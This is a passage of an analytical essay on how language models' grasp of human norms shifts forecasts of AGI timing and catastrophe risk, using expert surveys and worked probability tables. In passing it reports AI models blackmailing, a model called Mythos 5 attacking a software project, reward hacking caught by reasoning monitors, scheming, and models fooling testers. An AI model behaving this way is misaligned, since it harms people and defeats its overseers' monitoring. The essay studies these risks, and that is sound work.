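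The exact dates deserve little trust. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates in the first two rows should be close together, yet they were about 70 years apart in 2023. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, the answers implied a wait of 17 years when respondents named the year by which they expected a 50% chance, and 34 years when they gave the probability for particular years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that researchers have to make several judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

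The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more trustworthy than the dates themselves. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported waits of 29 and 46 years for the same two wordings, so the wait shortened by 12 years under both. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but respondents from the original two held much the same opinions as everyone else.

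Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. Both surveys asked about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song, and the dates came forward by only one year on average, with eleven moving later. Most of the tasks seemed fairly close already, so their dates had less room to come forward. Still, the contrast suggests that respondents changed their general impression of how close AI was more than their view of any particular ability.

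### What the same researchers thought about risk

The surveys also asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median answer for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in every survey, perhaps partly because people like round numbers. The average fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

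The median answers to more direct questions about extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, were 5% or 10%. In both 2022 and 2023, the median was higher for extinction caused by human inability to control AI than for extinction caused by AI in any way. These answers would be inconsistent if they came from one person, because the second outcome includes the first, but different respondents answered the two questions.

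Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, which could have skewed the result if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, responds that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that campaigners did not produce the result, but it does not show that the 5% is accurate. A 2022 forecasting project found lower median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100: 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

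One survey question is about something close to the value specification problem. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a machine's goals may not match human values, which are "(at best) very difficult to pin down", and that any capable machine will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Russell compares the result to the story of King Midas, because "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

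There is little sign that researchers have started to rate this problem as less important or less difficult, as they might have if the new language models had convinced them that values are easy to specify. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found that 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found the same percentage. The share who ranked it among the most important problems in the field fell from 21% to 13%, but the share who dismissed it as unimportant or unreal also fell, from 18% to 14%. The question combines the difficulty of specifying values with the danger of machines that seek power, so someone could have become less worried about one and more worried about the other without changing their answer.

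### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results had not appeared when Grace wrote about it in October 2025. Newer forecasts come from other groups, and they differ by almost twenty years.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters about the future of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The median expert thought it 80% likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

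The 2050 date assumes that the panel eventually agrees, and there is a 20% chance that the panel never will. The overall probability of agreement reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall probability probably reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

People who work on AI safety expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in the field surveyed 59 attendees. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. These estimates describe a small and worried community because, as critics pointed out, people who think AGI is far away or not very dangerous are unlikely to become AI safety leaders.

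Forecasters particularly interested in AI progress also expect AGI soon. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 among participants in the project's previous forecasting exercise. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from 2039 to 2031 between 2023 and 2025.

| Survey | What AI must be able to do | Date for a 50% chance |
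|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | 2050 for experts, if it happens before 2100 |
| Summit of AI safety leaders, 2026 | More than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
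| AI Futures Project | Every cognitive task, better than people | 2030 |

Differences in definition don't explain the whole disagreement. The safety leaders' definition includes physical jobs, and some of them said they would have given earlier dates for office work alone. The expert panel's definition leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach, but the panel still gave a much later date. However, the panel set a high bar for each occupation, and it had to predict when most of its own members would agree that AGI had arrived, which might be some time after it does.

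The experts seem to be underestimating how fast AI will progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% reliability. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase they expected by December had happened by May.

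But people can predict such measurements well and still disagree about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the year's progress about as well as those who expected human-level AI later. Some of the disagreement is over what test scores mean. Ege Erdil, for example, expects AGI to take decades. Someone with his view can expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that they show how close AGI is.

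### How much of the shift belongs to the grasp of norms

Language models learned to write code, solve problems and hold conversations in the same years that they showed a good grasp of norms. Companies also began to invest far more in them. The surveys can't separate the effects of these changes on forecasts. None of the specific tasks AI Impacts asked about concerns moral judgement. The nearest is telephone banking, where the machine must not annoy customers more than human staff do.

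Someone who credits the grasp of norms with the whole shift would be counting general progress as if it were progress in one ability. Suppose that fluent language models were 60% likely by 2023 if AGI is near and 20% likely if it is far off. Because human writing is full of moral content, suppose also that a fluent model grasps norms 95% of the time if AGI is near and 90% of the time if it is far off, and that no other model does. The likelihood ratio for someone who hears only that models grasp norms is

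(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 3.2

This apparently strong evidence that AGI is near comes almost entirely from the models' fluency. Someone who already knows that models are fluent gets a ratio of only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06.

These numbers are invented, but there is some reason to think that a system with enough text can learn norms easily. Even the small models that Zhu and Lazar tested had much of the relevant knowledge, so having it is weak evidence of how close AI is to AGI. Models also had some grasp of norms by the time of AI Impacts' 2022 survey, but the average forecast had barely moved.

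The share could be larger for two reasons. First, some people had expected common sense to be the last great obstacle to AGI, and for them a machine that understands what people mean removes the main reason to think AGI is far away. Second, the grasp of norms helped to speed up AI development, so it can bring AGI closer as well as being evidence that it is close. Assistants became popular partly because they could work out what users wanted, which fits the strong preference for RLHF models that surprised Leike. Useful products attract investment, which pays for more powerful models.

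It seems reasonable to credit the grasp of norms with between a twentieth and a fifth of the shift. That is about eight months to two and a half years of the 13-year shift in the AI Impacts surveys. The lower figure roughly matches the invented example, and the upper one allows for the effect on investment. No survey has included a direct question about this, so both figures are guesses.

### An old remark about understanding English

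For some people, progress in language should have been much stronger evidence. The LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010) criticised Yudkowsky for claims that put people off the subject of AI risk. A sceptic in the discussion could imagine a machine someday understanding an English sentence, but thought a superintelligence controlling Earth's destiny was on a completely different scale.

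Another commenter replied that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder" than understanding a sentence in English, in the sense that Einstein was only modestly smarter than George W. Bush. The commenter noted that computers took only a few decades to go from playing legal chess to beating grandmasters, and doubted that going from understanding English to controlling the Earth would take that long. Yudkowsky answered "Well said."

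The remark came up again in the 2023 dispute over what MIRI had predicted. Barnett took it as some support for the claim that Yudkowsky had expected machines to understand human concepts only around the time they became superintelligent. Others read it as a claim only about timing, that superintelligence would follow soon after machines understood language. Bensinger accepted that people could call it a failed prediction about language, but denied that it showed Yudkowsky had thought language was a major part of the alignment problem. One participant did not think it had failed, because the commenter had allowed up to a few decades.

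The original discussion suggests that the remark was about timing, since the sceptic had doubted that superintelligence was possible and had not mentioned alignment. But the remark also implies that machines would not understand English until fairly late in the sequence of events, which gives Barnett's interpretation some indirect support.

Anyone who believed the remark in 2010 should have seen fluent language models as a sign that superintelligence was probably no more than a few decades away. Another commenter had a good reason for caution, which was that people could once have said the same about chess and would have been wrong. A defender of the remark replied that understanding a language requires a much deeper model of the world than playing a game does. That is plausible, and language models have proved far more general than chess programs. But they could answer questions in good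 English years before they could do most human work, which suggests that at least some kinds of understanding were easier to build than the remark assumed.

### Why more time might help

The case that an earlier arrival is more dangerous rests on preparation that money cannot speed up much. Attendees at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety was shorter of talented people than of funding. A rich donor can double a budget in a day, but it takes years to train a good researcher or an official who understands AI. Attendees also broadly agreed that voluntary safety commitments need stronger governance and independent oversight, which governments and companies take time to build.

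Alignment research also depends on trial and error. Anthropic had nearly eliminated blackmail by its models by the end of 2025, but newer models soon failed in new ways. If each round of finding and fixing problems takes about a year, advanced AI arriving five years earlier would leave researchers with about five fewer rounds.

However, an extra year of preparation is probably more useful once researchers have nearly human-level systems to examine. They could not have studied how Mythos 5 talks itself into attacking a stranger until a model like it existed. Much of the earlier work relied on guesses about what advanced AI would be like, and some of those guesses were wrong. The length of time between the first nearly human-level systems and AGI may therefore matter more than the date on which AGI arrives.

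### Why an early, gradual arrival might be safer

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the case for AGI arriving soon in "Planning for AGI and beyond", a company statement from February 2023. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was for AGI to arrive soon and then lead slowly to far more powerful systems. They expected this to make coordination easier and to give people more time to solve safety problems by experiment. OpenAI was trying to build AGI itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

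Part of the argument concerns accumulated computing power, often called a compute overhang. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told respondents that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years. Suppose this trend continues and AGI needs one more good idea. A budget that might run 10,000 copies of the system if someone has the idea in 2030 would run 200,000 if nobody has it until 2040. The later arrival would be a much greater shock, and institutions would have less chance to adapt as the technology grew.

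This argument is strongest if a lack of ideas holds AI back while unused computing power accumulates. It is weaker if developers already use about as much computing power as they can afford, as they have tended to do with language models. In that case there is no large stock of unused hardware, and progress depends on buying more. Early success can also make the problem worse, because profitable AI gives companies a reason to build more chips and data centres. Someone who wants to delay AI could avoid an overhang by limiting hardware as well as research.

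The argument also depends on gradual change after AGI, which an early arrival does not guarantee. The surveyed AI researchers thought a sudden change was possible but unlikely. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, they gave a median probability of 10% that machines would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence. They expected AGI sooner in 2023 than in the earlier surveys, but were no more confident that the change after it would be gradual.

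### What the evidence can tell us

AGI will arrive for the first time only once, so nobody can compare early arrivals with late ones. The available evidence is mostly about what people believe, and it weakly suggests that an earlier arrival is more dangerous.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 675 researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one, so researchers did not agree that faster progress is worse. But the question covered all of AI's effects on humanity, and someone who hopes for new medicines might prefer faster progress even while believing it raises the risk of catastrophe.

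People who expect AGI sooner tend to be more worried. Among the 59 respondents at the summit, the correlation between the date they gave for AGI and their estimate of existential risk was −0.25. This correlation is weak, and if the two were unrelated, a group of this size would still show one at least as strong about one time in eighteen. Judging from the spread of their answers, risk estimates were about 1.5 percentage points higher for each year earlier that respondents expected AGI.

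The same pattern appears between groups of researchers. Grace reports that in the 2023 survey, people whose first degree was from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was also higher.

Neither pattern shows that an earlier expected date causes greater worry. Someone who thinks AI progress tends to come in sudden jumps may expect AGI to be both soon and dangerous. The researchers educated in Asia may differ from the others in many ways besides their timelines. The averages over time don't show the pattern either. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved 13 years earlier, but the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell.

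### A rough size for the timeline effect

The timeline effect is approximately

*D* × *s* × *k*

where *D* is the number of years by which the forecast moved, *s* is the share of that movement that belongs to the grasp of norms, and *k* is the increase in the probability of catastrophe for each year that AGI comes sooner. For the AI Impacts surveys, *D* is 13. The estimates above put *s* between 0.05 and 0.2.

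The hardest number to choose is *k*. The pattern among the safety leaders suggests 1.5 percentage points, but that is probably too high for a forecast that moved from 2060 to 2047, because the leaders' answers mostly concern the next decade, and losing one of the last seven years before AGI should matter more than losing one of the last thirty. If *k* is half a percentage point and *s* is 0.1, the timeline effect is an increase of 0.65 percentage points. With the highest values of both, it is 3.9 points. If OpenAI's argument is right, *k* is negative, and earlier arrival reduces the risk.

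For someone who already expects AGI within a few years, *D* has to be smaller than 13, but each lost year may add more risk. They should be especially careful about *s*, because they have usually already seen models write software and carry out long tasks. Learning that the models also understand manners and morals should move their forecast very little.

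## Combining the effects in one estimate, with worked numbers

The specification effect lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe and the timeline effect raises it, so the net effect depends on how large each one is. To combine them, it helps to reduce the future to four cases. AGI arrives either early (say, before 2040) or late, and human values are either easy or hard to specify. Each case has a probability, P, and carries its own risk of catastrophe, R. The total risk is

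P(early, hard) × R(early, hard) + P(early, easy) × R(early, easy) + P(late, hard) × R(late, hard) + P(late, easy) × R(late, easy)

In the simplest version, learning that language models grasp human norms changes the four probabilities and leaves the four risks alone.

### Why the directions alone give no answer

In *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990), the computer scientist Michael Wellman presented his method for reasoning about uncertain events using only the direction of each influence. An arrow from one event to another gets a plus if, whatever else is true, the first event never makes the second less likely, and a minus if the first never makes the second more likely. His earlier paper, *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the rules for combining arrows. Signs along a single path multiply, so a plus followed by a minus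 makes a minus. When two paths lead to the same event, two pluses make a plus and two minuses make a minus, but a plus and a minus make a question mark.

Models' grasp of norms affects the risk of catastrophe along two such paths. It raises the risk by making early AGI more likely and lowers it by making easy specification more likely. Because these effects oppose each other, their signs alone don't determine whether the overall risk rises or falls.

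*Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 1998) uses the example of a flu jab. The jab makes flu less likely and pain more likely, and both flu and pain reduce a person's well-being. Nobody can tell from these directions alone whether to have the jab, but that doesn't mean it makes no difference. Most people can decide easily once they know roughly how bad flu is and how much the jab hurts. A question mark means that the net effect could be large in either direction, and only magnitudes can settle which.

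Working out the direction of a change takes only some of the numbers. Liu and Wellman's method adds numbers to a network a little at a time and stops as soon as the direction is clear. To tell whether the risk went up or down, we have to compare the two effects, but we don't need to know whether it started at 5% or 50%.

Storror Carter (2022), in *A note on incorrect inferences in non-binary qualitative probabilistic networks*, showed that many of the framework's conclusions fail when events can take more than two values, because the framework relied on a symmetry that does not hold in that case. The argument above uses two-valued events (early or late, easy or hard), so this problem does not affect it, but a model with many possible arrival dates would need more care.

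### Two large revisions that cancel out

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 40% if AGI arrives early and values are hard to specify, 25% if it arrives early and they are easy, 25% if it arrives late and they are hard, and 10% if it arrives late and they are easy. These numbers are invented, on the assumption that early arrival adds 15 percentage points of risk and easy specification removes 15.

Someone starts out 30% confident that AGI will be early and 30% confident that specification is easy, and treats the two as independent. After seeing what language models can do, they raise both figures to 70%.

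| Case | Risk in this case | Probability before | Contribution to total risk | Probability after | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and hard | 40% | 21% | 8.4 points | 21% | 8.4 points |
| Early and easy | 25% | 9% | 2.25 points | 49% | 12.25 points |
| Late and hard | 25% | 49% | 12.25 points | 9% | 2.25 points |
| Late and easy | 10% | 21% | 2.1 points | 21% | 2.1 points |
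| Total | | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |

The total is 25% both times, though the person now expects a very different future. They used to think AGI would probably come late and that nobody would know how to tell it what people value. Now they think it will probably come early, to developers who do know how. The two futures are equally dangerous on these numbers, so moving probability from one to the other doesn't change the total.

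The same person's estimate would have risen to 31% if they had revised only their timeline, and fallen to 19% if they had revised only their view of specification. Two people could therefore start with the same beliefs, accept the same evidence and end up 12 percentage points apart without either making an arithmetic error.

### When the revisions stop cancelling

On these numbers the total risk simplifies to

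25% + 15% × P(early) − 15% × P(easy)

The break-even condition follows from this. Risk stays the same if

(extra risk from early arrival) × (rise in P(early)) = (risk removed by easy specification) × (rise in P(easy))

Risk rises if the left side is larger and falls if the right side is larger. In the example, both sides equal 15 × 0.4, or 6 points, so the risk does not change.

The balance depends on the 70% estimate for easy specification, which was Anna's final figure in the earlier example of three readers. Ben, who had half expected models to pick up norms from text anyway, reached only 40%. With his figure and the same change in timeline, risk rises to 29.5%.

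Prior beliefs about timelines matter just as much. Someone who was already 70% confident of early AGI has less room to raise that estimate. If they raise it to 75%, and their confidence on specification rises from 30% to 70%, their estimate of risk falls from 31% to about 26%, because the good news about specification outweighs the small change in timelines.

The example also attributes the whole change in timeline to the models' grasp of norms. If that grasp accounts for only a tenth of the change, as in the earlier estimate of the timeline effect, P(early) rises from 30% to 34%. The risk then falls to 24.1% with Ben's view of specification and to 19.6% with Anna's.

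The estimate so far assumes that easy specification is equally useful whenever AGI arrives. But developers in a hurry might have a good account of human values and no time to build it into their systems or test the result. If the early-and-easy case therefore carries a risk of 35% instead of 25%, the original revision of both probabilities from 30% to 70% raises the total risk from 25.9% to 29.9%.

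| What the person believes | P(early) | P(easy) | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30% → 70% | 30% → 70% | 25% | 25% |
| Revises only the timeline | 30% → 70% | stays at 30% | 25% | 31% |
| Revises only specification | stays at 30% | 30% → 70% | 25% | 19% |
| Evidence about specification is weak | 30% → 70% | 30% → 40% | 25% | 29.5% |
| Already expected early AGI | 70% → 75% | 30% → 70% | 31% | about 26% |
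| Grasp of norms explains a tenth of the timeline change | 30% → 34% | 30% → 40% | 25% | 24.1% |
| Early AGI leaves no time to use the knowledge | 30% → 70% | 30% → 70% | 25.9% | 29.9% |

If there is no time to use the knowledge, no amount of good news about specification can restore the balance. Even if the person became certain that specification is easy, their risk would be 0.7 × 35% + 0.3 × 10% = 27.5%, which is still above where they started. The break-even condition then needs another term on the left, because easy specification removes 10 points less risk when AGI is early:

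15 × (rise in P(early)) + 10 × (rise in P(early and easy)) = 15 × (rise in P(easy))

With the extra term, the estimate depends on whether early arrival and easy specification are correlated. They probably are to some extent, because if scaled-up language models lead to AGI, it will arrive fairly soon and know a lot about people. If the chance of both is 60%, instead of the 49% that independence implies, the final risk is 31% instead of 29.9%. A correlation would not change the total in the original example, which depends only on the two separate probabilities.

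The condition can also fail in the optimistic direction. If OpenAI was right that early AGI followed by gradual progress is safest, then early arrival reduces risk. Both paths would then lower the estimate, with no tradeoff between them.

Precise figures may overstate how much anyone knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides you haven't seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, and a single number would hide that range. The same approach works with the four cases. If someone can only say that P(early) is now between 34% and 70% and P(easy) between 40% and 70%, their estimate of the risk is between 19.6% and 29.5%. They started at 25%, so they can't say whether it went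 up or down.

### Risk by a certain date and risk at any time

Many published estimates give the risk by a particular year, such as 2100. Earlier arrival of AGI raises these estimates even if it doesn't make AGI more dangerous, because more of the danger falls before that year.

In the original example, suppose that any catastrophe would follow soon after AGI. The risk of catastrophe by about 2040 then comes only from the two early cases. The revision almost doubles this risk, from 8.4 + 2.25 = 10.65% to 8.4 + 12.25 = 20.65%, but doesn't change the risk of catastrophe at any time. People with the same beliefs can therefore report different changes in the danger, depending on which of the two risks they use.

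*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks in the spring of 2023 discussing their disagreement. At the end, their median estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were far apart, at 20% for the worried group and 0.12% for the sceptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, the estimates were closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

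Some of this agreement comes from the wider range, which included a halving of the population and very low well-being. But timing clearly mattered too. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 and 2450.

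If a sceptic of this kind saw signs that AI was progressing quickly, they could make their estimate of the risk this century much higher and keep their estimate of the total risk about the same. The right estimate to use depends on the decision. A government planning the next ten years needs the risk by a given date, while someone asking whether humanity is likely to survive AI at all needs the total.

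### Adding harmful uses and human effort

The four risks in the example cover AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Systems that do what people ask can also cause a disaster if those people are malicious or reckless. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that there is a tradeoff between reducing these two dangers. Nobody can use AGI to set up a dictatorship unless it reliably follows their instructions, so many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. They think some ways of aligning AI might avoid this, and they consider it essential to have good governance and to make systems harder to manipulate.

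Suppose misuse adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe where specification is hard and 6 where it is easy. The four risks become 42%, 31%, 27% and 16%. The revision from 30% to 70% on both counts, which left the total unchanged before, now raises it from 28.2% to 29.8%. Revising specification alone still lowers the total, but by 4.4 points instead of 6. If misuse added 15 points more where specification is easy than where it is hard, easy specification would no longer reduce the total risk.

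A dictator who rules through obedient AI leaves a human in control, so that outcome is not a catastrophe in the sense used so far. Anyone who wants to include it has to count it in both the earlier and later estimates, or the risk will seem to rise just because the definition got wider. When a misaligned AI uses its knowledge of people to manipulate them or fool its testers, that danger belongs in the original four risks, not under misuse. It makes the easy cases more dangerous and so shrinks the gap between easy and hard cases.

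Good news about specification could also affect risk through how people react to it. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, described risk as "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks that international coordination and heavy spending on safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7%. If the good news makes people try less, risk goes up in all four cases. An increase of 6 percentage points in each would cancel the example's entire benefit for someone who revises only specification. There are early signs of people relaxing. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, left his job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw no point in more speculative work.

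But impressive AI can also make people try harder. Six of the worried participants in the 2023 project lowered their estimates during it, and three of them cited greater attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public since the release of GPT-4. So it is also uncertain whether this path raises or lowers the risk, and the answer may change as alarm at a new technology gives way to familiarity.

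### Readable reasoning in opaque systems

Several people have publicly weighed the good and bad news about language models without writing down a formula. Their conclusions depend on different inputs, but mostly not on how well models grasp norms.

During the 2023 dispute over MIRI's predictions, Yudkowsky called the success of deep learning "a huge update against alignment success", because deep learning produces systems whose workings nobody understands. He called the central role of language models a small update in favour, because sentences in human language might become an essential part of how an AI thinks, which would let people read its reasoning.

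Opacity makes all four cases more dangerous, and readable reasoning makes them somewhat less so. Both are separate from the timeline and specification effects. Yudkowsky saw little hope in language models' ability to answer questions about values, since he thought no sensible plan would put a model's predictions of moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather give it goals such as corrigibility, roughly a willingness to let people correct it, and he thought human writing couldn't teach these goals because humans don't have them. He believes the example's easy cases are almost as dangerous as its hard ones. If so, raising P(easy) from 30% to 70% hardly reduces the danger, and it offsets almost none of any extra danger from early arrival.

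One critic replied that the training data does contain these goals, because people write about them. The data does contain the concepts, and a model can explain corrigibility well. But Yudkowsky's point is stronger if it is about conduct, because human writing has many examples of people being kind and very few of a powerful agent calmly accepting that others may rewrite its goals.

Another critic said that AI systems are not opaque, because developers can read and change every number inside them. The reply was that developers can do this without understanding the systems. That is true, but researchers have since learned to use some of that access. They have also found that written reasoning is more useful than Yudkowsky implied with the word "small". In one test, a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its reward hacking, while a monitor that saw only its actions caught 60%.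 Relying on written reasoning is still risky, because in replays of Mythos 5's attack, many of the runs that ended in an attack contained no explicit thought about harm.

### Whether AI can finish the alignment work

Leike is much more optimistic, mainly because he expects AI to do the remaining work. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Such a model would be roughly at human level, so researchers could still read and check what it did, and it could then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence.

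If he is right, the early arrival of AGI adds less risk than it seems to, because the same progress also produces AI systems that can do alignment research. He reports that Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This benefit is modest compared with what the plan will need.

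Leike admits that his team made little progress in 2025 on tasks whose quality is hard to measure, which include alignment research. He expects to address this by concentrating on problems where progress is measurable and by letting models try many ideas. A reader objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same ones. Earlier evidence supports this worry, since even models from different companies misjudged the same everyday situations in the same direction.

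His optimism also depends heavily on how well recent models had behaved in tests. Six months after he wrote, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. Someone who shares his reasoning could become less optimistic because of that attack without changing their view of what models know about values.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sketches curves to express his intuitions. He agrees that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but he thinks alignment is not improving fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. He doesn't think AI can take over the work yet, and he expects further progress to take many rounds of experiments. In the meantime, companies will keep using AI for increasingly important tasks.

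Alignment can improve while danger grows. If AI systems do ten times as many high-stakes tasks and fail half as often per task, the number of failures still rises fivefold. Barak said that each tenfold increase in capability requires the error rate to fall by some further factor. He didn't specify the factor, and his conclusion depends on it.

Barak takes most comfort from how rarely he sees models scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of their own. As long as that remains true, developers can use one model to monitor another. The grasp of norms directly reduces risk here, because a monitor has to recognise bad behaviour. Critics replied that developers train away the misbehaviour they can detect, so a model will look better over time whether or not it has improved. Barak accepts that tests miss some misbehaviour, but he doubts that the amount they miss can be unlimited.

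Barak thinks the worst news is that governments and institutions are not preparing. He calls this perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he rejects a pause as impractical and doubts that governments would use the time well. If society wastes whatever time it gets, late arrival is nearly as dangerous as early arrival in the four cases. A shorter timeline then adds less risk than it would if society used the time well, but the total risk is higher because the late cases are more dangerous.

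### A lower estimate and a missed deadline

A LessWrong essay from early 2026 on the difficulty of alignment comes closest to explicitly weighing progress against time. Its author, who had thought about AI risk since 2009, had at least halved his estimate of the chance of disaster, but he still thought the work would very likely not be finished in time.

He measured the problem in person-years of full-time work. By his rough estimates, making steam engines safe took 15,000–30,000 person-years over two centuries, and the rocket research that led to the Moon landings took about 3.5 million. AI safety had used between 3,600 and 27,000. Comparing how far each field had progressed after a similar amount of work, he judged that alignment was probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than reaching the Moon. He guessed that the work on alignment was 10–20% done.

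He is optimistic partly because models understand people. He thinks language models have made the old worry about the complexity of values trivial. But he also says that superintelligence threatens human survival mainly because it might not care what people want, whether or not it understands them. So models' understanding of people could not, on its own, have lowered his estimate very much. His other reasons for optimism are readable reasoning, better tools for examining models from the inside, and the discovery that a model's character is easy to change, though he recognises that the last also helps malicious users.

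The pessimistic half of his verdict comes from extrapolating the field's growth, which was about 20% a year. At that rate, the total work ever done multiplies by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, in five years, so work that is 10–20% done becomes 25–50% done. He hoped to have at least five years before AGI and wanted alignment finished by then. If growth rose to 50% a year, the total would quadruple and the work would be 40–80% done.

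Extending his calculation shows how much the outcome depends on the timeline. If progress stays proportional to effort, growth of 20% a year completes the work in about 9 years starting from 20%, or 13 years starting from 10%. He thought AGI might be anywhere from 5 to 20 years away, so under these assumptions the work would finish too late if AGI arrived in 5 years, but in time if it took 20. A person can therefore have good reasons to become more hopeful about alignment and still expect the work to finish too late.

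One reader objected that researchers today achieve far more in a year than engineers did in the nineteenth century. The author replied that his 10% was based mostly on progress in the last five years, so it already reflected modern productivity. The person-year figures are less reliable than that exchange suggests, because he got them by asking chatbots. When the chatbots searched a wider range of sources, ChatGPT's estimates for AI safety were well above Claude's. But the most important input is the share of the work already done, and he describes his estimate of it as a gut feeling. If alignment were half done, growth of 20% a year would finish it in about four years.

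## Checking whether only one effect was counted, and why

In the original example, the same evidence led to an estimate of 31%, 19% or 25%, depending on which effects the person counted. We can't tell from an estimate alone which effects were counted, so to find out whether real observers left any out, we have to look at what they said about each one.

Someone who never mentions an effect may have missed it, considered and rejected it, or counted it years before. Leaving it out of a long essay is better evidence of an oversight than not mentioning it in an interview, where a journalist chooses the questions.

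### Hinton and Bengio on timelines

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, both publicly expressed alarm about AI in the first half of 2023. Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. In May 2023 he said he no longer thought so. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the BBC chatbots weren't yet more intelligent than people but "soon may be".

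Hinton gave his reasons in a talk that week, which Sara Brown describes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that language models had about a thousand times as much knowledge as any person, that copies of a model could instantly share whatever one of them learned, and that models were starting to reason with common sense. Only the common-sense reasoning is close to a grasp of norms.

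Hinton considered what models learn from human writing, but only as a danger. He said that an AI that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli would be very good at manipulating people. Nothing in Brown's account suggests that Hinton asked whether the same reading would make it easier to tell an AI what people want. On this evidence, he counted the timeline effect and one harmful use of the models' knowledge, but missed the specification effect.

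Bengio's revision was just as large. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, from June 2023, he wrote that he had shortened his forecast for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years because of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee the next month, Bengio (2023) reported that Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates too. LeCun still dismisses the existential risk, so a shorter timeline does not by itself make someone a pessimist.

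Unlike Hinton, Bengio addressed the optimistic reading. His FAQ includes the suggestion that alignment is "a non-problem" because a superhuman AI would understand people's needs and values. He replied, "I wish you were right," but said that an AI might understand what people want and still not do it, which is the distinction between knowing and caring. He added that it is hard to make sure an AI understands human values, since even laws fail to convey society's intentions to companies that look for loopholes.

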